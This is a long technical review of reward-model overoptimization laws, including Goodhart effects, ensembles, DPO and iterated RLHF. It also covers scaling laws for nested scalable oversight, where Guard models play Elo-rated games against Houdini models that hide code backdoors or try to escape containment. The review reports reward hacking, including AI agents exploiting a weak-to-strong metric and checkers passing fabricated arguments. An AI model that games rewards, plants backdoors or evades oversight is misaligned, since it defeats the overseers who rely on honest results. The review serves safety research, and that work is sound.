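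*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential curve. It proves that with such rewards, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, suppose the starting policy's probability of scoring above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. A new policy could score above 1,000 one percent of the time and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of about 0.15 nats. A second policy could instead score above a million once in 100,000 answers, which raises the average by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the starting policy's scores followed a bell curve, the second policy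 would have a far larger divergence than the first, because very high scores would be much rarer.

If the goal itself is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy can hardly improve it. All the extra proxy reward then comes from errors, and the answers are on average no better than at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty does not prevent it, because the policy moves so little that the penalty is small. Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist, and whether training finds one depends on how it is done.

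More encouragingly, they also prove that if the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can make the average goal arbitrarily high. A similar result holds for selecting answers above a proxy threshold, if the error's tail is light enough. The second rise in the flawed-proxy example has the same explanation. Once flawed answers are common enough, selecting for a higher proxy score means selecting the better answers among them.

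Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, to see which case applies in practice. They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts, and Starling's scores for these were roughly normally distributed. They also gave both reward models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The Pythia model's scores for these looked normal, but an outlier made Starling's ambiguous.

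Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the tests also used an algorithm designed to find adversarial inputs to search for high-scoring sequences. The best sequence it found was so improbable that producing it one percent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence, yet doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence against a tail heavy enough to exploit, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured total reward rather than its error, which can't be observed without knowing the true reward.

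If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, lasting overoptimization cannot occur, but Gao and colleagues observed a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that answers with large errors also tend to be worse. They concede that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

Errors can depend on quality even if they average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of average have a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy scores all other answers perfectly. A proxy score of 10 could come from an exceptional answer or from an ordinary one with a very large error, and the second is far more likely. They say quality approaches zero under extreme selection, but it should approach 1, because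 ordinary answers at the upper edge of the range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Either way, quality stops improving even though proxy reward can keep rising.

### Which shapes are possible

Under best-of-n, the whole gold curve follows from the relationship between gold reward and proxy rank. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to describe four possible shapes. Gold reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, which the paper calls "reward grokking". The paper determines the shape from whether gold reward rises or falls with proxy rank at the bottom and top of the ranking.

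They also claim to prove that for any bounded true reward the curve has at most one turning point, but this is too broad. In the example with the flawed proxy, gold reward rises, falls and rises again, and capping that reward at ten standard deviations would make it bounded without visibly changing the numbers. The proof relies on a theorem about averages of a fixed function, but the function it averages changes with n. A developer who sees gold reward fall therefore can't conclude from this result that it will never recover.

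A weaker claim does hold. The best-of-n curve cannot change direction more often than a plot of average gold reward against proxy rank, from the worst-ranked answer to the best. This is because the change in gold reward from n to n + 1 samples is a weighted sum of the plot's slopes, with weights that shift toward the top ranks as n grows. If gold reward rises with proxy rank and then falls, as it would if the reward model went wrong only at the top, the curve is guaranteed to have a single peak. In the flawed-proxy example, the plot changes direction twice, first where the flawed answers begin and again among them.

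A developer can check this by scoring one sample of answers with both the proxy and a more trusted judge. Khalaf and colleagues use such paired scores to calculate where to stop. In one experiment, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the true reward fall as the proxy reward rose among the top-scoring answers. Even when this affected only the top 5 percent, a softer selection rule, which gives lower-scoring answers some chance of being selected, achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. A sample of 50 almost always includes an answer from the top 5 percent, so best-of-n almost always selects one of the affected answers.

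This suggests that the peak under best-of-n could also mark the point where the samples start to include the proxy's most attractive errors, so its position would depend on how rare those errors are. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also argues that a proxy can fail for reasons other than distance from the starting policy. A large error may already be present near the start, and optimization may only make it more frequent. In that case, a smaller β could mean that errors have become rarer, rather than that the reward model scores unfamiliar answers more accurately.

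Wahi also points out that an inaccurate proxy doesn't necessarily cause a decline. A reward model that scores every answer ten points too high still ranks them all correctly. In other cases, performance on the goal doesn't change. In one production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's approval of the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

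### What preference data can support

Aouad and colleagues use the same exponential trick to derive their data ceiling, which is about σ√(2 log(pM)) for M comparisons, where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The lower of the two ceilings limits the gain, and a gain of that order is achievable in principle. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to compare every pair among 774 answers, rank them, and pick the highest-ranked relevant answer for each prompt. This method uses the data less efficiently than reaching the ceiling would require, but when K and pM are large, its guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The result also holds for noisy comparisons, although it may require more of them.

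In their experiments, the evidence for √(log M) over the closest alternative, log M, is uneven. The table shows the near tie for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, along with results for larger proxies, noisy labels and exponential tilting. Exponential tilting is an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and it reweights sampled answers according to their proxy scores. The numbers are shares of variance explained (R²).

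| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | noiseless | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| 4 billion | noiseless | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 |

With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better. About a third of the labels in these runs differed from the noiseless ones, which is closer to the disagreement among human judges. The abstract's range of 97 to 99 percent for the fit of the square-root law covers only the noiseless runs. Each curve has two free coefficients and is fitted to only ten data points, so near ties like this are not surprising.

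The fitted curve, a + b√(log M), is also less constrained than the theory, because the researchers chose a and b freely to match the data, while the theoretical ceiling depends on σ and p. They treat p as a stylized quantity and did not measure it, though it determines which ceiling applies. Their largest n, 8,192, corresponds to a KL of about 8 nats. If p were 1, the data ceiling would exceed the KL ceiling for any M over about 1,500, and more data would no longer raise the combined ceiling. The data ceiling stays the lower one up to 300,000 comparisons only if p is about 0.005 or less. That assumption may be realistic, since most answers to one prompt are useless for another.

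Aouad and colleagues used four prompts to check the assumption that gold rewards are normally distributed. They found that low scores were more spread out than high ones, which is fairly harmless because the ceiling on gains depends mainly on the high scores.

They advise setting the KL budget at about log(pM) and warn that a larger budget risks overoptimization. But their theory only puts an upper limit on the gain and does not give the size of any decline, so the decline has to be measured on actual reward models.

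### How bad the decline could be

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* addresses the loss more directly, using a more abstract model. Consequentialist objectives score outcomes, not the actions that led to them. In the model, an agent that knows its environment chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper examines how much information about the designer's true reward the proxy must contain for the result to be safe.

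The model defines a catastrophe as any performance below a threshold set between the performance levels of two agents. The first knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, so it will probably achieve little and do little harm. If it were a coding agent at an electricity company, the grid would keep running as it does today. The second understands its environment perfectly but pursues an arbitrary objective, so it could do far more damage. The danger therefore comes from competence, and the paper argues that, under its conditions, a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent would need an impractically large amount of information.

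Information in this model is measured in bits, and a comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit about the designer's preferences. The 90,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used for training therefore contain at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. This illustrates the concern but doesn't show where a real system's threshold lies. Finding that threshold would require specifying the possible outcomes, how likely each candidate reward function is to be the true one, and what the agent can do. The model gives a reason to expect severe losses from a very capable optimizer, but it does not provide a value for β.

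### Which parts of the curve come from theory

The parts of the overoptimization curve have different kinds of support:

| Part of the curve | Basis | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in proxy reward | Derived | Independent noise; goal and noise both normal |
| Reward first grows in proportion to √KL | Derived | Small, smooth changes to the policy |
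| The gain stays below σ√(2·KL) | Derived | High gold rewards no more common than under a bell curve |
| More comparisons raise the ceiling only as fast as √(log M) | Derived | Independent, normal gold rewards; comparisons, not KL divergence, are the limit |
| Best-of-n has a single peak | Derived | Gold reward rises and then falls once with proxy rank |
| The peak itself grows as √(log M) | Fitted, with theoretical support | Nearly tied with log M in several runs |
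| The penalty is βd for best-of-n and β log d for reinforcement learning | Fitted | The same shape continues over the range of use |
| The values of α and β, and their trends with reward-model size | Fitted | The gold model stands in adequately for people |
| α reflects regressional Goodhart and β extremal Goodhart | Interpretation | No other mechanism produces the same curve |

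## Applying the overoptimization law to other training methods and other judges

The coefficients in the overoptimization laws come from one family of language models, one set of prompts and one gold reward model. Developers who use a different training method or judge need to know how much of the result still applies. It might be only the general pattern, in which quality rises and then falls. The same functional form might also fit the new measurements, with α and β re-estimated. Most usefully, the old coefficients might still hold, so developers would not have to repeat the experiments.

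Gao and colleagues needed different penalty terms for best-of-n and reinforcement learning even within their own project. They also tried prompts from WebGPT, an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, but noted only that the results looked similar.

Coefficients are hard even to compare across studies, because α and β are in units of the gold reward and every gold model has its own scale. The location of the peak depends only on the ratio α/β, so it is a fairer comparison, as long as both studies measure distance the same way.

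### Why KL divergence does not compare methods

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. Best-of-n only selects among answers sampled from the starting policy, so its KL divergence grows roughly as log n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in steps, each starting from the last. Without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps.

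Some of that movement has nothing to do with reward. Suppose training teaches a policy to open every answer with a phrase that the starting policy used once in a thousand answers, and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, the same as for best-of-n at n = 2,700, yet the answers may be no better. Now suppose that 5 percent of the starting policy's answers contain a serious error, and a new policy avoids all of them. That improvement requires a KL divergence of only −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. KL divergence gives clean trends within one method, presumably because the share of movement unrelated to reward stays fairly steady, but that share can differ a lot between methods.

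Researchers also estimate KL divergence in different ways. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiments with openly available models. They used the usual formula for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning they averaged half the square of the log probability ratio. This average is close to the KL divergence only when the trained policy is close to the initial one. If applied to whole answers, it would give at least 50 nats for a policy whose true divergence is 10. Coste and colleagues warn that the horizontal scales for best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ.

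Proxy reward is another possible axis, and Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike on it. Reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it peaked at a higher gold reward. However, their attempts to model proxy reward failed, so this axis gives no way to convert best-of-n coefficients into reinforcement learning ones.

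### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which follows from the reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty.

1. The objective is the average reward minus w times the KL divergence, where w is the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy takes the starting policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(reward/w), and rescales the results to add up to one.
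2. Solving this for the reward gives w times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the starting probability, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt.
3. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the log ratio in place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy directly until it predicts people's choices.

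Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use the same log ratios with other loss functions.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested all three. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 posts with human-written ones, and they used the model's win rate in place of gold reward.

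The rise and fall appeared with every method. Under weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and more training made them worse. IPO was the least affected, and its largest model showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with a different model, Gemma 2, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

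These results support a reward that rises in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, and then declines, but they do not show whether the penalty grows with d or with log d. The reinforcement learning law, d(α − β log d), had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but that quadratic is a weak rival. Because KL is d², its curve starts out flat when plotted against d, while both the small-step argument and the earlier experiments have reward rising in proportion to d from the start. A quadratic in d had about the same error as the reinforcement learning law, and apart from a possible constant, it is the best-of-n law.

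With 256 posts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which makes such similar curves hard to tell apart. Neither law can be exactly right for win rates, because both eventually fall without limit and a win rate cannot go below zero.

The decline may also have a different cause. In ordinary RLHF, the policy writes new answers during training and the reward model may misjudge them. Direct methods train on a fixed set of comparisons and never score a new answer. Rafailov and colleagues argue that many different policies can fit those comparisons equally well. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. If the starting policy treats those two alike, any policy that gives them equal probability fits the votes equally well, including one that gives each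 1 percent and puts 98 percent on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that never appeared in training. The same hump can therefore arise even when no reward model scores unfamiliar answers, which is another reason not to infer a mechanism from the curve's shape.

Model size had a larger effect here than in the original experiments, where policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL divergences under the same penalties and began to decline almost immediately. The two results may be compatible, because in direct methods one network serves as both policy and reward model. The effect of size here may therefore correspond to the earlier finding that β falls as the reward model grows.

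Later studies did not support Gao and colleagues' suggestion that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons might predict how well it withstands optimization. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between win rate and how accurately the model predicted preferences. The weak relation they found for IPO came entirely from differences in model size. Coste and colleagues compared five ordinary reward models that differed only in their random seeds and found that the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

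### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds should gain βd log k more than covering it in one round. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the k rounds together gain d(α − β log d) + βd log k, where the first term is the one-round law.

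For a fixed total distance, each additional round adds less to this extra gain. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. But the formula also implies that a developer should increase the total distance. If every round stops at its own peak, k rounds gain k times as much as one, which again cannot hold for large k. The table uses the same made-up coefficients as before, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

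| Rounds | Gain over a fixed total distance (d ≈ 7.4) | Gain if every round stops at its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 5.9 |

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured four rounds of RLHF. They did not fit the law, but their results bear on both assumptions. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled comparisons on 1,000 prompts, proxies with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from the labels, and a policy with 410 million parameters trained for 6,000 steps. Most designs had eight runs with different random seeds.

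The best design sent the policy back to its starting point at the beginning of each round and trained the new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The curve of gold reward against KL divergence improved from round to round, so the coefficients were not constant in this setup. If they had been, every round would have traced the same curve, because the policy starts over and its KL divergence doesn't accumulate across rounds. Part of the improvement came from having more data, but the curve also improved considerably when each reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. Comparisons drawn from a more optimized policy were therefore more useful than the same number drawn from the original one.

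Gold scores for first-round policies fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, while those for later rounds with the same restart stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Improvements shrank after the third round for most designs, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Distances do add up if each round continues from the previous round's policy. This design performed worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to prolonged training reducing the variety of the policy's answers, which limited what later rounds could improve. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies produced steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover.

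The predicted benefit depends on stopping each round early, and these rounds ran well past their peaks, so this failure is not a clean test of the formula. It still casts doubt on the assumption that every round starts fresh with the full α, because a policy that has already overoptimized may gain less from the next reward model.

### What ensembles change

An ensemble replaces the single proxy with several. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. The first took the average. The second took the lowest of the five scores, so an answer could score highly only if every model gave it a high score. The third subtracted a multiple of the scores' variance from their average, which penalized answers that the models scored differently.

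They also made the labels noisier than in the original experiments by flipping 25 percent of them, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. Without this noise, they had difficulty seeing any decline under best-of-n, even at n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Going much further was impractical, because generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts already took about 700 GPU-hours, and each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

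With noisy labels, best-of-n overoptimized a single proxy reward model and the average of five, but not the lowest-score or variance-penalized ensembles. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent without label noise and 75 percent with it. Under reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance-penalized ensembles reduced the decline in gold score, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which kept the gold score considerably lower.

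This is a problem for the law's functional form as well as its coefficients. Both laws eventually turn downward if β is positive and become straight lines in d if β is zero, so a gold score that rose and then stayed level would fit neither law. Coste and colleagues' best-of-n runs end too early to show whether the score stays level or eventually falls.

Ensembles can only catch errors that their members do not share, and these five had the same architecture, pretraining and data. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, concludes more cautiously that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Wolf and colleagues later combined the reward models from successive rounds. Averaging the smaller proxies gave no significant gain over using only the latest model, but by the fourth round, ensembles of the larger ones approached the results of pooling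 all the data.

### Gold models, automatic checkers and people

The gold model and the proxies in the original experiments all came from GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. The effect of this correlation depends on the kind of error the gold model makes.

In a mild case, the gold score equals human judgment plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the proxy contains no information about human judgment beyond what the gold score contains. The regressional identity then applies a second time. Each point of gold reward corresponds to the same fraction of a point of human judgment, so α and β are both multiplied by that fraction. This reduces the gain but does not move the best stopping point. In a worse case, the proxy and the gold model overrate the same answers. Optimization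 moves toward those answers and the gold score rises, but human judgment would peak earlier than the gold score. Curves fitted to gold scores cannot show which case applies.

Using a gold model and proxies from different model families should reduce the errors they share. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold model and Qwen-based proxies, but their fitted law does not cover the decline.

Many developers now use other judges for training. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that all of these judges compress a rich human goal into a simpler score, which they call the proxy compression hypothesis. A language model that grades answers passes on its own blind spots. An automatic checker, such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with the known answer to a math problem, may give full marks to a fabricated argument that reaches the right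 answer. The hypothesis is qualitative as they state it. They predict that stronger optimization will find such gaps between the score and the goal, but they don't give a curve.

The original laws do not carry over directly to a checker that only passes or fails answers. If the starting policy passes 5 percent of the time, a policy that always passes needs only 3 nats of KL divergence, and there is no more proxy reward to gain after that. On a single prompt, best-of-n cannot make quality rise and then fall, because more samples make the chosen answer more likely to pass but do not change the mix of passing answers. Average quality therefore moves steadily from that of failing answers toward that of passing ones, then levels off. Reinforcement learning can change the mix, for instance toward answers that exploit a gap in the tests, so it can still make quality fall after the pass rate has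 stopped rising.

For human judges, only the basic pattern has direct support, which comes from the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues. A brief literature search found no overoptimization law with coefficients fitted to human ratings, and in September 2026 Aouad and colleagues still listed tests with human preferences as future work. Cost is an obvious obstacle. Measuring one win rate to within a standard error of 1 percentage point takes about 2,500 independent judgments. Testing ten levels of optimization for each of eight reward models would take 200,000 judgments, about three times as many as in the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues published.

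## Fitting the odds that a weaker system can oversee a stronger one

Human judgment becomes unreliable, as well as expensive, once an AI system knows more about a task than the people checking it. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising such a system. In one common proposal, people supervise a system they can still check, and once they trust it, it supervises a slightly stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight.

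The proposal is qualitative. It implies that several small steps can work where one large step would fail, but it does not specify how large a step can be, how many to take or how often the whole chain succeeds. Engels and colleagues compare this with other dangerous technologies, for which regulators set numerical limits on risk. In the United States, for example, a nuclear reactor's annual chance of core damage must be below one in 10,000.

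### Performance gap recovered

An earlier attempt at a number came from OpenAI. In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and sometimes becomes more accurate than its teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out their procedure in three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels and test it. The result is the weak performance.
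2. Train a large model on labels written by the small one. The result is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train the same large model on correct labels instead. The result is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the three scores are 60, 72 and 80 percent, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the poor labels did not lower its score.

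Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a measured ratio, not a fitted parameter. No curve relates it to the gap between the weak and strong models, so the PGR for one pair doesn't predict the PGR for another. Calculating it also requires correct labels to establish the strong model's ceiling, and nobody has those labels in the cases scalable oversight is meant for.

Later results suggest that a simple curve would be hard to find. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students trained on artificially corrupted images did worse than their weak teachers for 11 of 19 types of corruption, so their PGR was negative in those cases. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements both when the two models are close in size and when the strong model is bigger, so the size gap alone doesn't determine the result.

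The training method matters even more. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Both results came from the same pair of models, so neither number measures how well a teacher of one size can supervise a student of another.

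The best method also worked on math and coding data, but a second method worked only on math. The researchers tried a third method, with a PGR of 0.78, on a production-scale model, and the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Some of the agents' methods exploited the metric, as a later section covers.

### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels and colleagues wanted a relationship that could predict the outcome of oversight for pairs of systems nobody had tested. They treated oversight as a game won by either a Guard, usually the weaker system, or a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. They had fourteen language models play both roles and recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini.

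They summarized the results with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard wins 50 percent of games when the ratings are equal, about 9 percent when it is 400 points behind, and about 1 percent when it is 800 points behind. This is the Bradley-Terry curve used to train reward models, but in different units, with one point of reward corresponding to about 174 Elo points. As with reward scores, only the differences between ratings matter.

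Each model has two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The researchers chose the ratings that made the observed wins and losses most likely. Each rating describes skill at one task, so predicting an untested model's skill requires relating these ratings to a broader measure of ability. The researchers used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

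### From general ability to skill at one task

A model's task rating is a function of its general rating, with three linear segments. Below a certain general rating, the model cannot play the game at all, and its task rating stays at a low constant value. Above that point, the task rating rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, then stays flat. The curve has four coefficients: the height of the lower plateau, the general ratings where the rise starts and stops, and the slope between them.

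The slope is how many points of task skill come with each point of general ability. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that an Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, with 400 points for every factor of ten. A linear relationship between two Elo ratings is therefore a power law between the two strengths, with the slope as its exponent. A model with ten times the general strength is ten times as strong at the task if the slope is 1, but only about three times as strong if the slope is 0.5.

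A set of models may cover only part of the curve, so Engels and colleagues fitted four versions (with neither plateau, each one alone, and both). They compared the versions using the Akaike information criterion, which scores closeness of fit with a penalty for every extra coefficient.

They first tested the form on a toy game, Counting-to-21. Players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying only "1" and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. The language models wrote programs that played the game against each other.

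All three parts of the curve appeared. The weakest models often broke the rules, the middle ones played better the higher their general ability, and the strongest played the winning strategy. A few models did better as first player than their general rating predicted, which Engels and colleagues attribute to the limits of Chatbot Arena as a measure of intelligence.

The test shows that the form can describe a real game. But the upper plateau was almost guaranteed, because Counting-to-21 has a perfect strategy that fits in a few lines of code. Nobody knows of a perfect strategy for overseeing an AI system, so the test gives little information about whether or where oversight skill levels off.

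### Four games with different slopes

The four oversight games differ in which side gains more from general ability.

In the party game Mafia, one player secretly works against five others, the Guards, who discuss their suspicions and vote to remove someone. Both sides improved with general ability, but the Guards improved more for the same gain in ability.

In Debate, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge, who is the Guard, picks one answer. Judges performed better as their general ability rose, while debaters' performance hardly changed, and the pattern was similar across four sets of 20 questions. Each pairing matched one judge with one model that argued both sides, so any extra debating skill helped the correct answer as much as the wrong one. The debater result therefore doesn't show that capable models are poor at deception.

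In Backdoor Code, the Houdini must hide a flaw in a program and the Guard must notice it. Houdinis' ratings were lower overall but rose more steeply with model capability, so the fitted lines eventually cross. More capable Houdinis more often wrote a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to escape the Guard. The fitted line would therefore show an improvement in programming as an improvement in deception.

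Wargames simulates an AI company in which one model, the Houdini, tries to escape and another, the Guard, tries to contain it. A third model narrates events and decides who wins. The forum post, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that both sides improved and the Guards improved faster, but the Houdinis' results were scattered much more widely around the fitted line. The narrator was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, a version of which also played, so these ratings partly measure how well players convince one model.

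### Calculating the chance that a chain holds

One can calculate the success rate of nested oversight from the two fitted lines. In the simplest case, both lines have a slope of 1 and no plateaus. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. With one step, the Guard oversees that system directly. With two steps, it first oversees a model 200 points above itself, and if it succeeds, that model becomes the Guard for the final system.

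The result depends on how much the game favors the Guard. Let h be the Guard's head start, the number of points by which its task rating exceeds the Houdini's when both have the same general ability. If g is the total gap in general ability and n the number of equal steps, the Guard is g/n − h points behind in each step. Since every step must succeed, the chance for the whole chain is

p = (1 + 10^((g/n − h)/400))^(−n)

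With no head start, the Guard is 400 points behind in a single step and has a 9 percent chance of success. With two steps, it is 200 points behind at each, so it has a 24 percent chance per step and a 6 percent chance of succeeding at both. A head start of 400 points makes the first Guard's task skill equal to the final system's, so a single step succeeds 50 percent of the time. With two steps, the Guard is 200 points ahead at each and succeeds 76 percent of the time per step, so both succeed 58 percent of the time.

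| Head start (points) | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 94% |

The qualitative idea that small steps are better holds only under some conditions. At a gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only if the head start exceeds about 174 points. At that head start, a single step succeeds about 21 percent of the time. Below a gap of about 240 points, two steps don't beat one at any head start. Engels and colleagues prove that with a very large head start, the best number of steps approaches g × (ln 10)/400, where g is the gap. This is 2.3 for a gap of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

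If the slopes are equal, adding steps also can't keep a chain reliable across an arbitrarily large gap. With a head start of 400, each 200-point step succeeds 76 percent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 25 percent of the time across a gap of 1,000 points and 6 percent across a gap of 2,000. A steeper slope for Guards changes this, because each new Guard has a larger advantage than the last. The slopes therefore affect predictions about much stronger systems more than any other coefficient does.

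Using the fitted lines for each game and the best number of steps, the researchers calculated these success rates for a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Steeper slope | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 percent is far higher than those of the other three games, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites it as the protocol with the highest rate. But a judge who tosses a coin succeeds half the time, so 51.7 percent is only about 3 percent of the way from guessing to always being right. Random play almost never wins the other three games, so their rates are not directly comparable with debate's. The Elo formula has no floor at 50 percent, so it is also a questionable choice for debate.

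In the forum post, the success rate is near zero for gaps above about 1,000 points. In the later version of the paper, the rate for Debate instead levels off at about 50 percent, which is again no better than chance.

### What the success rates rest on

The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. A chain that spans 400 points must therefore include at least 126 points outside the tested range, however many steps it has. All four success rates depend on the assumption that the lines stay straight there, with no plateau for either side, although the functional form was designed to include plateaus. The predictions would be too optimistic if Guards reached a plateau early and too pessimistic if Houdinis did.

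Even moderate errors in the slopes matter at this distance. In the example with no head start, the Guard wins a single step 9 percent of the time. If the Houdini's slope were 1.25 instead of 1, the Houdini would be 500 points ahead and the Guard would win 5 percent of the time. With a slope of 0.75, the Guard would win 15 percent of the time.

The horizontal axis is also an uncertain measure of ability. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, so a model can gain points through style. If newer models gain rating without gaining ability, the fitted slopes will be too shallow for models whose ratings reflect ability. People have no rating on this scale, although the first Guard in a real chain would presumably be a person or a group of people.

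Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and acknowledge that dependence between steps could compound errors or reduce them. For a two-step chain with 76 percent success per step, the true chance of success could be anywhere from 52 percent, if the failures never coincide, to 76 percent, if they always do. Assuming independence gives 58 percent, which is nearer the bottom of that range.

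A larger assumption is that when the overseer wins a game, the overseen model becomes a trustworthy Guard. Catching a hidden player in Mafia, or a flaw in one program, doesn't change that model's aims. The calculation needs an extra stage in which successful oversight produces a system that will oversee the next one honestly, and none of the games includes it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a theoretical preprint, makes the related argument that certifying a system at each stage never produces a single lasting guarantee. The argument concerns guarantees that hold in general, so it doesn't rule out a chain of oversight that usually works.

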